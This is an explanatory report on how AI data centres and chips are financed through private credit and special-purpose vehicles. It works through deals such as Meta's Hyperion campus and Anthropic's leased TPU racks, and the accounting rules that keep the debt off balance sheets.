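# Private credit and off-balance-sheet financing of AI infrastructure, and what it means for AI safety

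## What is off-balance-sheet financing, and why is AI built with it?

Off-balance-sheet financing lets a company use an expensive asset without recording all the debt that funds it among its own liabilities. Airlines have leased aircraft on similar terms for decades. Since about 2025, companies building AI data centres have used this kind of financing on a very large scale. A separate company borrows the money, buys the building or the chips, and rents them to a technology company, which pays over several years out of income it hopes to earn.

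These deals involve two kinds of technology company. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre operators: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models and mostly rent their compute, meaning chips and the data-centre capacity to run them. The groups overlap, since Google has its own frontier lab.

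### A machine that costs 100

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes on a given date. The difference is equity, the owners' share. Suppose a firm has assets worth 200 and owes 40. It borrows another 100 to buy a machine, so it now has assets worth 300 and owes 140. Its debt has risen from 20 percent of its assets to 47 percent, and the next lender will ask about that ratio.

Now suppose the firm leases the machine. An investor sets up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists for one transaction. The SPV borrows 100, buys the machine and leases it to the firm for 12 a year. The machine and the debt are on the SPV's balance sheet. The firm's borrowings stay at 40 unless accounting rules require consolidation, which means including the SPV's assets and debts in the firm's own accounts.

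Under current American rules, a tenant must still report a liability on its balance sheet for most leases of more than a year, equal to the present value of the rent it has committed to pay. If this lease runs for four years, the liability is about 42 at an interest rate of 6 percent. So the firm uses a machine worth 100 but reports a liability of 42, and only once the machine arrives and the lease begins.

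If the SPV repays its loan in equal instalments over twelve years, it still owes about 74 when the four-year lease runs out. The firm may then renew or leave. Few lenders would accept that risk, so the deal's designers add protection. The SPV's owner might put in 10 of its own money, so that the SPV borrows only 90. That debt might be split into slices called tranches, each with its own interest rate and place in the order of repayment, such as 60 senior and 30 junior. If the tenant stops paying in the first month and the machine sells for 70, the senior lenders get their 60 back, the junior lenders get 10 of their 30, and the owner gets nothing. Lenders may also ask for a backstop, a third party's promise to cover some of their losses if the tenant stops paying.

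Lenders may prefer lending to the SPV over lending to the firm because the SPV's debts and business are restricted. A lender to the firm has a claim on the whole business but shares it with all the other creditors, and the firm can take on more debt next year. The SPV has one machine and one tenant, and its loan contract will normally forbid it to borrow more or go into another business. If the firm goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot seize the machine, because the firm never owned it. The SPV's lender has to judge whether the tenant will pay and what the machine would sell for if the tenant did not.

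The first judgement usually matters most. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) treats the reliability of the rent as the central question in data-centre financing, and long leases to hyperscalers with strong credit ratings as the foundation of the lending. Lenders are still exposed because many projects depend on one tenant, and a data centre built to that tenant's specification may be hard to let to another. Where the tenant is a young company with a poor credit rating or none, lenders look for a guarantee from its parent or from a hyperscaler. Otherwise, they have to rely on the building's value to a new tenant.

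Some lenders have a weaker claim than those in the machine example. In a common variant, the SPV owns only a share of a joint venture that owns the data centre. Cleary Gottlieb's *Investment-Grade Private Credit* (2026) points out that lenders to such an SPV have no direct claim on the data centre, only on the share. They rely on the technology company's contractual promises to the venture.

### Who the lenders are

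This money is usually called private credit, meaning loans and privately placed debt from funds, insurers and other lenders that are not banks. According to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, an institution owned by central banks), a fund typically locks in its investors' money for four to eight years, negotiates each loan directly with the borrower, and keeps the loan until the borrower repays it. Such funds managed about $100 billion in 2010 and more than $2.2 trillion by the start of 2026.

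In a private placement, the borrower sells its debt to a small group of institutions, which see the documents and negotiate the terms. The debt rarely trades, if at all, and outsiders may learn little more than the size of the deal. The issuer of a public bond, by contrast, publishes a prospectus, sells to hundreds of investors, and can watch the price move every day. Privately placed debt can still have a high credit rating. S&P gave a preliminary rating of A+ to the notes behind Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, one notch below Meta's own rating.

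Insurers are natural buyers because they owe annuities and other benefits decades from now and want long, steady investments to match. Many large asset managers have an affiliated insurer that can buy the notes their own SPVs issue. Pension funds also invest. The asset managers' funds often supply the ownership stake and borrow against it. Cleary Gottlieb gives an example in which a fund buys a stake for $1 billion and raises $900 million of that by selling notes at 5 percent. If the stake earns 7 percent, the fund collects $70 million, pays $45 million in interest and keeps $25 million, a 25 percent return on the $100 million it put in. If the stake earns 4 percent, the fund loses $5 million.

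Banks also support these vehicles with credit lines they can draw on, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). How much of the debt banks hold is uncertain. 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, a Chinese news report on a Brookings Institution podcast, puts the debt in such structures at about $1.4 trillion, with banks holding $700 billion to $800 billion of it. Aldasoro and colleagues counted a little over $200 billion of private-credit loans to AI-related companies, but their count covers direct loans by funds, averaging $169 million each, and probably misses most of the debt in the giant vehicles. The $1.4 trillion figure is a secondhand report of an interview remark, so it deserves less weight than a published count.

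### Why the technology companies need outside money

Until recently the hyperscalers, which were among the most profitable companies in the world, paid for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash left from customers' payments after running costs. Their capital expenditure, the money they spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, has now overtaken that cash flow. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, puts the five hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. He projects $800 billion or more in 2026, which would be the first full year in which it exceeds their operating cash flow. It first did so for a single quarter in the third quarter of 2025, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) on the New York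 Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

The credit-rating agency Moody's published a similar analysis on 30 November 2026, adding CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, to the five. As 界面新闻's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026) reports, Moody's expects the six to spend about $800 billion this year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Their cash flow after dividends was $644 billion in the twelve months to June. The difference between that and this year's spending, roughly $156 billion, is a fair guide to their funding shortfall, though the two figures cover different twelve-month periods and cash flow may have grown since June.

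Forecasts for later years vary much more. Morgan Stanley, cited by Cleary Gottlieb, expects $2.9 trillion of spending on data centres worldwide through 2028, of which about $1.5 trillion would have to come from outside the hyperscalers. That forecast depends on the companies carrying out their plans.

In Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario, $10.3 trillion would go into American AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. The calculation starts from a cost of about $41 billion for a campus drawing one gigawatt of power, two-thirds of it for chips and other computing equipment, and assumes that developers finish 183 gigawatts by 2032. Multiplying the two gives $7.5 trillion. Most of the remainder is work in progress on another 118 gigawatts due after 2032.

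The number of gigawatts is the uncertain part of the estimate. It comes from lists of announced projects, and the scenario includes half of the announced capacity that has no completion date, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026). The estimate has also changed, from 2.8 percent of GDP in an earlier Columbia Business School article to nearly $9 trillion and 3.2 percent in the version that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in October 2026. EconoTimes found no explanation for the change. Limited power may reduce the total further. Cleary Gottlieb considers the supply of electricity, not capital, the main limit on construction, and Moody's expects shortages of chips and power to make building slower and more expensive in 2027.

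Scenarios like this one also make the boom look larger than measured spending does. Aldasoro and colleagues put American spending on data centres and chip factories at about 1 percent of GDP in mid-2025, about the size of the shale-oil boom of the 2010s and half the rise in IT investment during the dot-com years. Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63 percent would exceed spending on the railways. Both figures can be right, because his is an average over eight years, most of which are still in the future.

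In 2023 and 2024, the hyperscalers still paid for nearly everything from cash flow. Their bond sales averaged only about $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026). They sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026 alone. The price of insuring their debt against default rose, most of all for those with weaker ratings. Private vehicles grew alongside the bonds. Meta closed the $27 billion financing for Hyperion in October 2025, at the time the largest private-credit deal ever, and by the summer of 2026 financings of $30 billion had become almost routine. These vehicles first held buildings and power equipment, and have begun to hold the chips too.

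### Why not just sell more bonds?

A hyperscaler with a good credit rating can borrow at 4 or 5 percent in the bond market. Raising money through a vehicle generally costs more, because investors expect a higher return for holding a complicated claim that they cannot easily sell. The companies must be getting some benefit that justifies the extra cost. The fullest accounts of this benefit come from lawyers and economists close to the deals, so they are partly advertising and partly inference.

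The most common reason given for off-balance-sheet financing is to protect credit ratings. A bond adds to a company's recorded debt, and enough recorded debt brings a downgrade, which raises the cost of all its borrowing. Cleary Gottlieb says that for a $5 billion project, the choice of structure can decide whether a company keeps its A rating. Rating agencies know about the leases, but the structure still improves the ratios they calculate. Moody's counts about $2.8 trillion of commitments by the five hyperscalers and leaves most of that out of its measure of their debt. In *Data Centers*, slides for a March 2026 talk, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) says the arrangements also preserve high equity multiples, the prices investors will pay per dollar of earnings.

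Flexibility is, at first glance, a better reason. Data-centre buildings last for decades, while the chips inside last perhaps seven years, and some people think three. A tenant with a short lease and options to extend can leave if demand disappoints or a better design comes along. However, lenders tend to ask for a guarantee that makes leaving expensive, so the tenant's real flexibility depends on the guarantee.

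Leasing also lets companies pay for infrastructure as they use it, which BIS describes as swapping a large upfront purchase for several years of operating expenses. This is convenient for a hyperscaler but close to a necessity for a frontier lab, which cannot pay $41 billion for a campus before the campus has served any customers. Van Nieuwerburgh observes that the labs have in effect been borrowing the hyperscalers' good credit by renting from them.

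The last motive is to raise money quickly and from a wider range of lenders. Aldasoro and colleagues list faster and more certain execution among the attractions of private credit, along with terms written for the risks of a particular construction project. Goldman Sachs, cited by Cleary Gottlieb, expects limits on how much of any one issuer's debt investors will hold to constrain borrowing somewhat more in coming years. That would push even companies unconcerned about their accounting ratios towards other lenders. The hyperscalers are not in financial difficulty, according to Chicago Booth. The strain is greater on smaller cloud companies and AI developers, which depend on outside funding from the start.

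### What is in dispute

People who connect this financing to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, make four claims. The first is that the vehicles obscure what a lab has committed to pay, so outsiders cannot tell how much financial pressure it is under. BIS calls the hyperscalers' version of this "shadow borrowing", and the evidence on labs comes mostly from Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026 and had to publish far more than its rivals. The second is that fixed payments push labs to release models quickly and test them less. The third is that the financial system becomes fragile when so much debt depends on so few tenants, although Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to conclude that the danger is comparable to earlier credit booms. The fourth, more hopeful claim is that lenders demand contracts, inspections and records of who owns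 which chips, which a regulator might be able to use to see, and perhaps limit, what the labs are building.

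## How does a typical deal work?

All four claims depend on contract terms that set who owes money to whom, for how long, and who pays if the tenant stops. The companies involved have published enough about three deals for outsiders to trace the payments. The first is for a hyperscaler's building, Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. In the second, a vehicle buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The third is for buildings at Lake Mariner in New York State, the best documented of those that a separate set of companies is putting up to house such chips for Anthropic.

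| | Hyperion | Anthropic's chips | Lake Mariner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Buildings, power and cooling | Racks of Google chips | Buildings |
| Owner | Joint venture of Blue Owl funds (80%) and Meta (20%) | AI XPV Platform, an SPV | TeraWulf's project companies |
| Borrower | Beignet Investor, an SPV | AI XPV Platform | TeraWulf's project companies |
| Who pays the rent | Meta | Anthropic | Fluidstack, with money from Anthropic |
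| Who supports the debt | Meta | Broadcom, for the senior debt only | Google |

### Hyperion, a campus for Meta

Meta had already begun building on its land in Richland Parish when it brought in Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm. Under the joint venture that Meta (2025) announced that October, funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 percent of the campus and Meta owns 20 percent. Each side agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs. Those costs include the buildings and the long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips, which Meta has to supply separately.

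At closing, Meta put in the land and the unfinished buildings, Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Meta, the future tenant, received cash because it had paid for everything up to that point and now needed to own only a fifth of it. If the contributions matched the ownership shares, the $7 billion bought 80 percent of a venture worth $8.75 billion, and Meta's fifth was worth $1.75 billion. Meta must then have put in assets worth about $4.75 billion before it received the $3 billion. These valuations are calculated from the ownership shares, not taken from Meta's announcement.

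Blue Owl's funds borrowed most of their share of the money through an SPV named Beignet Investor. The debt was more than $27 billion and the equity roughly $2.5 billion, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's briefing *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development*. PIMCO, a large bond manager, was the anchor investor. The asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to the reporter Sharon Goldman (2025) in *Meta's $27 billion bet*.

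Those amounts total nearly $30 billion, but 80 percent of the development cost is only $21.6 billion. Interest probably explains much of the difference, because bondholders expect it from the start and Meta pays no rent until the buildings are ready. At the bonds' yield of 6.58 percent, interest on $27 billion is about $1.8 billion a year, so the total over three years of construction would exceed $5 billion.

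It is a little unclear what the bondholders can claim. ArentFox Schiff describes Beignet Investor as the joint venture itself, which would put the borrower close to the campus in the ownership chain. Meta, however, describes the debt as part of the capital that Blue Owl raised, which suggests that the borrower is a company on Blue Owl's side whose main asset is the 80 percent stake in the venture. If so, the bondholders are in the weaker position that Cleary Gottlieb described, with a claim on a share of the venture but not on the buildings.

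The bonds mature in 2049 and amortise fully, so the borrower repays principal along the way and owes nothing at the end. The rent has to cover those payments. Yet Meta's leases have an initial term of only four years, with options to extend. The short term helps with the accounting, but as in the machine example, the lease can end long before the loan does.

Meta filled the gap with a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the venture if Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount. Suppose the agreed amount is $24 billion and the campus would sell for $15 billion when Meta decides not to renew. Meta would pay the $9 billion difference. If the campus would sell for $26 billion, Meta would pay nothing. These amounts are invented; the real thresholds are in the private contracts. The guarantee is capped and applies only under certain conditions.

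Meta's guarantee also ends before the debt does. It covers the first sixteen years of operations, while ArentFox Schiff describes bonds that span construction and roughly twenty years of operations. If the borrower made equal yearly payments over those twenty years, it would still owe about 31 percent of the principal, or some $8.5 billion, when the guarantee ended. For the last four years, the bondholders would depend on Meta staying or on another tenant renting a sixteen-year-old data centre. The actual repayment schedule may be faster, which would reduce the balance left when the guarantee ends.

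Investors demanded a higher yield because of these uncertainties. The A+ rating came from S&P alone, and Goldman notes that the 6.58 percent yield is close to what riskier "junk" borrowers pay. Had Meta borrowed the same money directly at 4 or 5 percent, it would have saved roughly $430 million to $700 million a year at the start. Part of that difference reflects the length of the bonds, which run until 2049, since lenders generally want higher rates on longer loans.

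Meta no longer owns most of the campus, but it may still carry most of an owner's risks. It manages the construction and will manage the property. In joint ventures of this type, the hyperscaler usually bears the risk of cost overruns and delays, according to *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, by the law firm White & Case. It also commonly signs a triple-net lease, under which it pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. White & Case traces the model to earlier projects such as liquefied natural gas plants.

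Hyperion's expected cost has already risen. In July 2026, Meta raised its estimate for the campus to more than $50 billion and its planned size to five gigawatts, so the original bonds now cover only part of the project. A week later, Meta announced a $12 billion data centre in El Paso, Texas, with BlackRock taking an 80 percent share. ArentFox Schiff expects that deal to follow the Hyperion structure.

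### Chips for Anthropic

Lenders to Hyperion are relying on Meta, which has large profits and a long record. Because lenders to Anthropic's chip vehicle are relying on a young company and on machines that lose value much faster than buildings, that deal has a shorter term and a guarantor other than the tenant.

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs with the semiconductor company Broadcom. Broadcom sells them in racks, cabinets that also hold networking equipment. Broadcom (2026) disclosed in a quarterly report that on 8 June it arranged for an "investor partner" to take over agreements to buy such racks, together with the leases under which a customer would use them. It named neither party. Apollo (2026), the asset manager that led the financing, identified the customer as Anthropic the next day and called the deal the largest private financing ever.

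AI XPV Platform, the vehicle that owns the racks, has $34.5 billion of debt in three tranches. The fullest public account of the vehicle's terms is *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. 李's *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, lists the buyers of each tranche.

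| Layer | Amount | Return | Buyers | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 point above Treasury yields | Banks | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Institutions, including Apollo's insurer Athene | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Investors, at a discount | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | Atlas SP, an Apollo business | No |

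The owner's own money makes up a little over 2 percent of the total, compared with about 8 percent at Hyperion. A stake that small cannot absorb much of a loss, which helps explain why the senior lenders wanted a guarantee.

Anthropic has committed to lease the racks for five years. The lenders release the $34.5 billion in about sixteen stages as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have released around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. The debt therefore grows roughly in step with the equipment that serves as its collateral, and Anthropic's rent starts small and rises. Starting in mid-2026, the racks go to sites run by the cloud company Fluidstack, according to the trade magazine Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026). Shortly before the deal closed, The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) listed the destinations as New York, Texas, Louisiana and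 Indiana.

A simple sum gives an idea of the rent. Suppose the vehicle borrowed the whole $30 billion of senior debt on one day at 5.75 percent and repaid it in five equal yearly payments:

yearly payment = 30 × 0.0575 ÷ (1 − 1.0575⁻⁵) ≈ $7.1 billion

The five payments add up to about $35.4 billion, of which $5.4 billion is interest. After two payments, the vehicle would still owe $19 billion. Anthropic's actual bill would differ from this illustration because the A1 notes carry a different rate, the money arrives in stages, and the rent also has to cover payments to the junior lenders and the owner. Repaying the B notes on the same five-year pattern would add about $1.1 billion a year.

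Anthropic's annualised revenue, its recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. A $7 billion bill would have used up most of that. By May 2026, revenue on the same measure had passed $47 billion. Investors assembled much of the financing before that jump, according to Epoch AI, so they were lending against growth that had not yet happened.

Broadcom provides a backstop in case Anthropic defaults. It can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and if a sale leaves the A1 and A2 holders short, it makes up the difference, up to $29 billion. Its exposure rises as racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays rent. The cap is slightly below the $30 billion of senior debt, perhaps because Anthropic will have paid off some of the early racks before the last ones arrive. Broadcom puts up no money at the start, and it has a strong commercial reason to help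 because its chip division kept about 62 cents of every dollar of sales as operating income in the quarter to May 2026.

Broadcom's backstop lowers the interest rate on the A2 notes by less than 2.75 percentage points. The A2 notes, which Broadcom supports, pay 5.75 percent, and the B notes, which it does not support, pay 8.5 percent. Part of that gap exists because the vehicle repays A2 holders first. A note that ranked equally with A2 but lacked Broadcom's support would pay a rate between the two, and the backstop is worth the difference between that rate and A2's. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as an upper bound, which comes to $660 million a year while the full $24 billion of A2 notes is outstanding.

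That bound is slightly too low because the B notes sold for 98 or 99 cents on the dollar, according to 李. Their buyers will earn more than 8.5 percent if the vehicle repays them in full, so the gap in actual returns is a little wider than the gap in stated rates. Even the wider gap isn't enough to determine how much of the difference is due to Broadcom and how much to the order of repayment.

On 26 October, four financial firms announced a $63 billion transaction for Anthropic, larger than the June deal. It again uses a new SPV, which will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to the lab. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the collateral. Blackstone, an asset manager that also took part in June, is the only firm committed to the second-lien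 debt, which ranks behind it. Broadcom supports an amount equal to the first-lien debt, and deliveries start in 2027.

KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a news report citing two people familiar with the matter, puts the first-lien portion at about $43.5 billion, or 69 percent of the total. In June, Broadcom supported 87 percent of the debt. Up to $19.5 billion of the new financing thus depends on Anthropic and the resale value of the equipment, compared with $4.5 billion in June. Investors may have become more comfortable with Anthropic as its revenue grew, or Broadcom may have wanted to limit its promises.

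There is some reason to suspect the latter. The two guarantees have a combined maximum of about $72.5 billion, compared with Broadcom's own debt of about $65 billion in May. The guarantees will not peak together, because Anthropic will have paid down part of the June leases by the time all the new equipment arrives. Even so, Moody's, which considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, warned that the risk would rise if Broadcom did several such deals in a short period.

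### Lake Mariner, a building for Anthropic

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI identified five sites where Fluidstack will rent data centres for Anthropic's racks. At Lake Mariner, the money moves as follows.

TeraWulf, the developer, supplies the site, the power connection and the builders. Its project companies have borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent to construct and own the buildings, and TeraWulf has promised to fund their completion. As each building is finished, Fluidstack starts paying rent on it under a ten-year lease with two five-year extension options. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and running the equipment. The project companies use Fluidstack's rent to repay the lenders.

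Fluidstack is the riskiest party for a lender, since it is much smaller than a hyperscaler. Google, which wants more of its chips in use, backs Fluidstack's lease. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either cover the missed rent and take over the lease or pay a termination sum that goes towards the debt. In return for this backing, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf.

Google's support for each lease takes effect only when the lease begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the building. ArentFox Schiff advises investors in deals of this kind to ask whether a backstop survives construction delays and whether it is conditional. Epoch AI suspects that those two doubts account for much of the 7.75 percent rate. Lake Mariner has no tranche without Google's support to compare with, so even a rough upper bound on the value of Google's promise cannot be estimated.

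The other four sites follow the same pattern, though the details of Google's support differ. Epoch AI gives their size as critical IT load, which is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. The last column is the debt divided by that load.

| Site | Developer | Critical IT load | Project debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
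| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

The debt is around $8 million per megawatt at three of the sites and over $13 million at River Bend and Meridian Arc. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion, with a third of it going on everything except the computing equipment, which implies about $13.7 million per megawatt for the buildings and power. On that estimate, lenders are financing nearly the whole cost of the buildings and power at River Bend and Meridian Arc, and about 60 percent at the other sites. The comparison is crude, because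 costs vary by site and Van Nieuwerburgh counts a campus's total power. At Abernathy and Meridian Arc, Fluidstack is both the tenant and a partner in the company that owns the building.

Five developers can build at the same time, each with a power connection and permits that took years to obtain, which Epoch AI thinks is the main advantage of spreading the work. As a result, Anthropic has two landlords for a single cluster of chips, each with its own lenders. One set of lenders has a claim on the racks and the other on the building, and Anthropic's payments have to reach both. Together, the lenders have lent or committed nearly $50 billion.

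The rack lease runs five years and the building lease ten, so Fluidstack will still owe rent on the building after the first racks come off lease. It will then need Anthropic to install new racks or another customer to move in. Anthropic is also taking on longer commitments elsewhere. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, uses other companies' filings to trace some of them, including a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky, which TeraWulf will deliver in 2027 and 2028.

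### Other ways to arrange it

CoreWeave, the chip-rental company, uses an older model in which it owns the chips itself, rather than an investor's SPV owning them. It usually does so through a subsidiary that also holds the customer's contract. The subsidiary borrows against both the chips and the contract, drawing the loan in stages as it buys chips. The customer's payments go towards the debt before CoreWeave can take out any profit. CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023 from a group that included Blackstone, and another $7.5 billion in 2024.

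The subsidiary resembles Anthropic's chip vehicle, but CoreWeave controls it and so includes the loans among its own debts. A lab that rents from CoreWeave can use the chips without counting those loans among its debts. Anthropic is one such customer, with a multi-year contract worth $6.8 billion, according to capefearadvisors.

Other suppliers make it much easier for a lab to leave. Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. According to the investment firm Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. On paper, that is $15 billion a year, about twice the illustrative rent on the June chips. But at any given moment, Anthropic is bound to pay for only about three months, or $3.75 billion. A lender could not safely lend SpaceX tens of billions against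 that contract alone. The cheap senior debt for the TPUs is possible because Anthropic gave up its freedom to leave when it took the five-year lease.

OpenAI has published less about its financing than Anthropic. Much of its computing power comes through Stargate, a joint venture that Capacity contrasts with Anthropic's use of many suppliers. Oracle has a role there somewhat like Fluidstack's, renting data centres that developers have borrowed to build and selling the computing to OpenAI. Because Oracle is a hyperscaler, its promise to pay landlords is much stronger than Fluidstack's. OpenAI may also later use the same chip financing as Anthropic. Broadcom and its partners designed the AI XPV Platform to fund more than 20 gigawatts of equipment through 2028 for several labs, including OpenAI, and the $34.5 billion for Anthropic was its first transaction.

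Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, responded in August 2026 with a larger plan. It signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to create financing platforms for buyers of its chips. The platforms are meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, according to Reuters' *Private credit roundup* (2026). A memorandum of understanding is normally a statement of intent, so the $500 billion is a target, whereas lenders have committed money to Anthropic's vehicles.

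Nvidia is also less committed to backing the debt than Broadcom is. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company has the option to backstop up to $125 billion, a quarter of the total. Huang reasons that Nvidia's chips are widely used and easy to move to another customer, so a lender who repossesses them will find a buyer. TPUs have fewer potential users, which may be one reason Broadcom had to promise more. In a Reuters column, Jonathan Guilford and Karen Kwok compared Huang to a car salesman whose eager customers cannot afford the car, and argued that the platforms exist because Nvidia's buyers cannot pay for the chips themselves.

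Both accounts could be right, since good collateral is most useful to a borrower who is short of cash. How well Nvidia's backstop would protect lenders depends on its terms as well as its size. If it absorbed the first losses on every loan, lenders would lose nothing on a loan until losses exceeded a quarter of it. If Nvidia instead guaranteed some loans in full and others not at all, repayment of three-quarters of the money would depend on the tenant's rent and the price of used chips.

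## Why does the debt stay off the balance sheet?

In October 2025, Meta raised about $60 billion to build data centres. About half of it, the Hyperion financing, does not appear on Meta's balance sheet as debt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025).

Three American accounting rules keep the debt off Meta's balance sheet. One determines whether Meta must include the joint venture in its own accounts, another how much future rent it records, and a third whether it records its guarantee of the campus's value. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees American stock markets, enforces them for listed companies.

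### Who controls the venture?

A company normally consolidates another business when it owns more than half of the votes. Votes are a poor guide to control of an SPV, because contracts may settle almost everything in advance. US accounting rules therefore have a separate category, the variable interest entity (VIE), for businesses that someone may control without a majority of votes. Accountants start with the VIE rules and use voting rights only where those rules do not apply (EY, 2024).

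A company must consolidate a VIE if it is the VIE's "primary beneficiary", meaning it has both power over the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance and a potentially significant stake in its losses or gains. FASB (2015) uses this test, which is now part of ASC 810, the consolidation chapter of FASB's rulebook. A lender that would lose heavily if the VIE failed, but has no say in running it, does not consolidate it. Neither does a manager who runs the property for an ordinary fee.

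Meta clearly has enough exposure. In its quarterly report for early 2026, Meta puts its maximum loss from the venture at $45.99 billion. That includes its ownership stake of $2.37 billion, rent of about $12.3 billion, and a guarantee threshold of about $28 billion. The remaining $3.3 billion or so must be what Meta still has to contribute to construction. Only the ownership stake is on Meta's balance sheet. Meta could lose the maximum only if the campus became worthless, and the guarantee threshold falls over time.

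Meta's decision not to consolidate therefore depends on who has power over the activities that matter most. Meta concluded that these are finding new tenants for the campus and selling its properties, and it says it has no power to direct them. It judged its own jobs, managing construction and running the property, to be less important.

There is some logic to this judgement. While Meta stays, the rent is largely settled and the venture's managers can do little to change it. If Meta leaves, the price they get for the empty campus could vary by billions of dollars. However, Meta would bear much of the cost of a bad sale because of its guarantee. Meta also decides whether the venture needs a new tenant, because only Meta can renew the leases. In its note, Meta says it considered expected payments under the guarantee when it made the judgement, but it gives no figures for them.

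One prominent critic is Jonathan Weil, a Wall Street Journal columnist who questioned Enron's accounting in 2000, before the energy company collapsed. According to McKenna's *Beyond the hype*, Weil considered some of Meta's assumptions implausible, particularly that other tenants could readily use a campus built to Meta's specifications.

Meta might have had to consolidate under an earlier version of the test, because its guarantee would have counted heavily. When FASB introduced the VIE rules in 2003, companies often had to calculate a VIE's expected losses and gains, and a party that bore most of the losses generally had to consolidate. Deloitte's *Expected Losses and Expected Residual Returns* describes how FASB reduced its reliance on that calculation in 2009 and 2015 and moved to a judgement about power. The old test was easy to evade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold small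 notes designed to absorb most of a vehicle's calculated losses, so that the buyer of the notes appeared to bear the risk instead of the bank.

Even if Meta consolidated the venture, the bonds might stay off its balance sheet. If Beignet Investor, the borrower, is a company on Blue Owl's side that holds the 80 percent stake, Meta would report the whole campus as an asset and Blue Owl's share as an outside investor's interest. The $27 billion of bonds would appear as Meta's debt only if Meta also had to consolidate Beignet Investor.

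### Four years of rent or twenty

Under the lease accounting rules, ASC 842, a tenant records a liability on its balance sheet when the lease starts. Hyperion's leases start in 2029, so for now Meta reports the commitment only in a note to its financial statements. The five hyperscalers have signed about $1.3 trillion of leases that have not yet started, according to *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026).

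When a lease starts, the tenant counts the rent for the period it cannot cancel, plus any extension it is "reasonably certain" to use. FASB gives no percentage for "reasonably certain," but Van Nieuwerburgh puts the threshold at about 70 percent. Meta can stay at Hyperion for up to twenty years, but its initial commitment covers only the first four.

The initial commitment of $12.31 billion works out at about $3.08 billion a year. Suppose that the rent never changes, Meta pays at the end of each year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The liability on the first day, in billions of dollars, is then:

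liability = 3.08 × (1 − 1.05⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.05

where n is the number of years that count.

| Years counted | Total rent | Liability on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $12.3 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 20 | $61.6 billion | $38.4 billion |

The short lease term keeps about $27 billion of liabilities off Meta's balance sheet even after the leases begin. The actual amount will depend on the rent in later terms and the interest rate in 2029.

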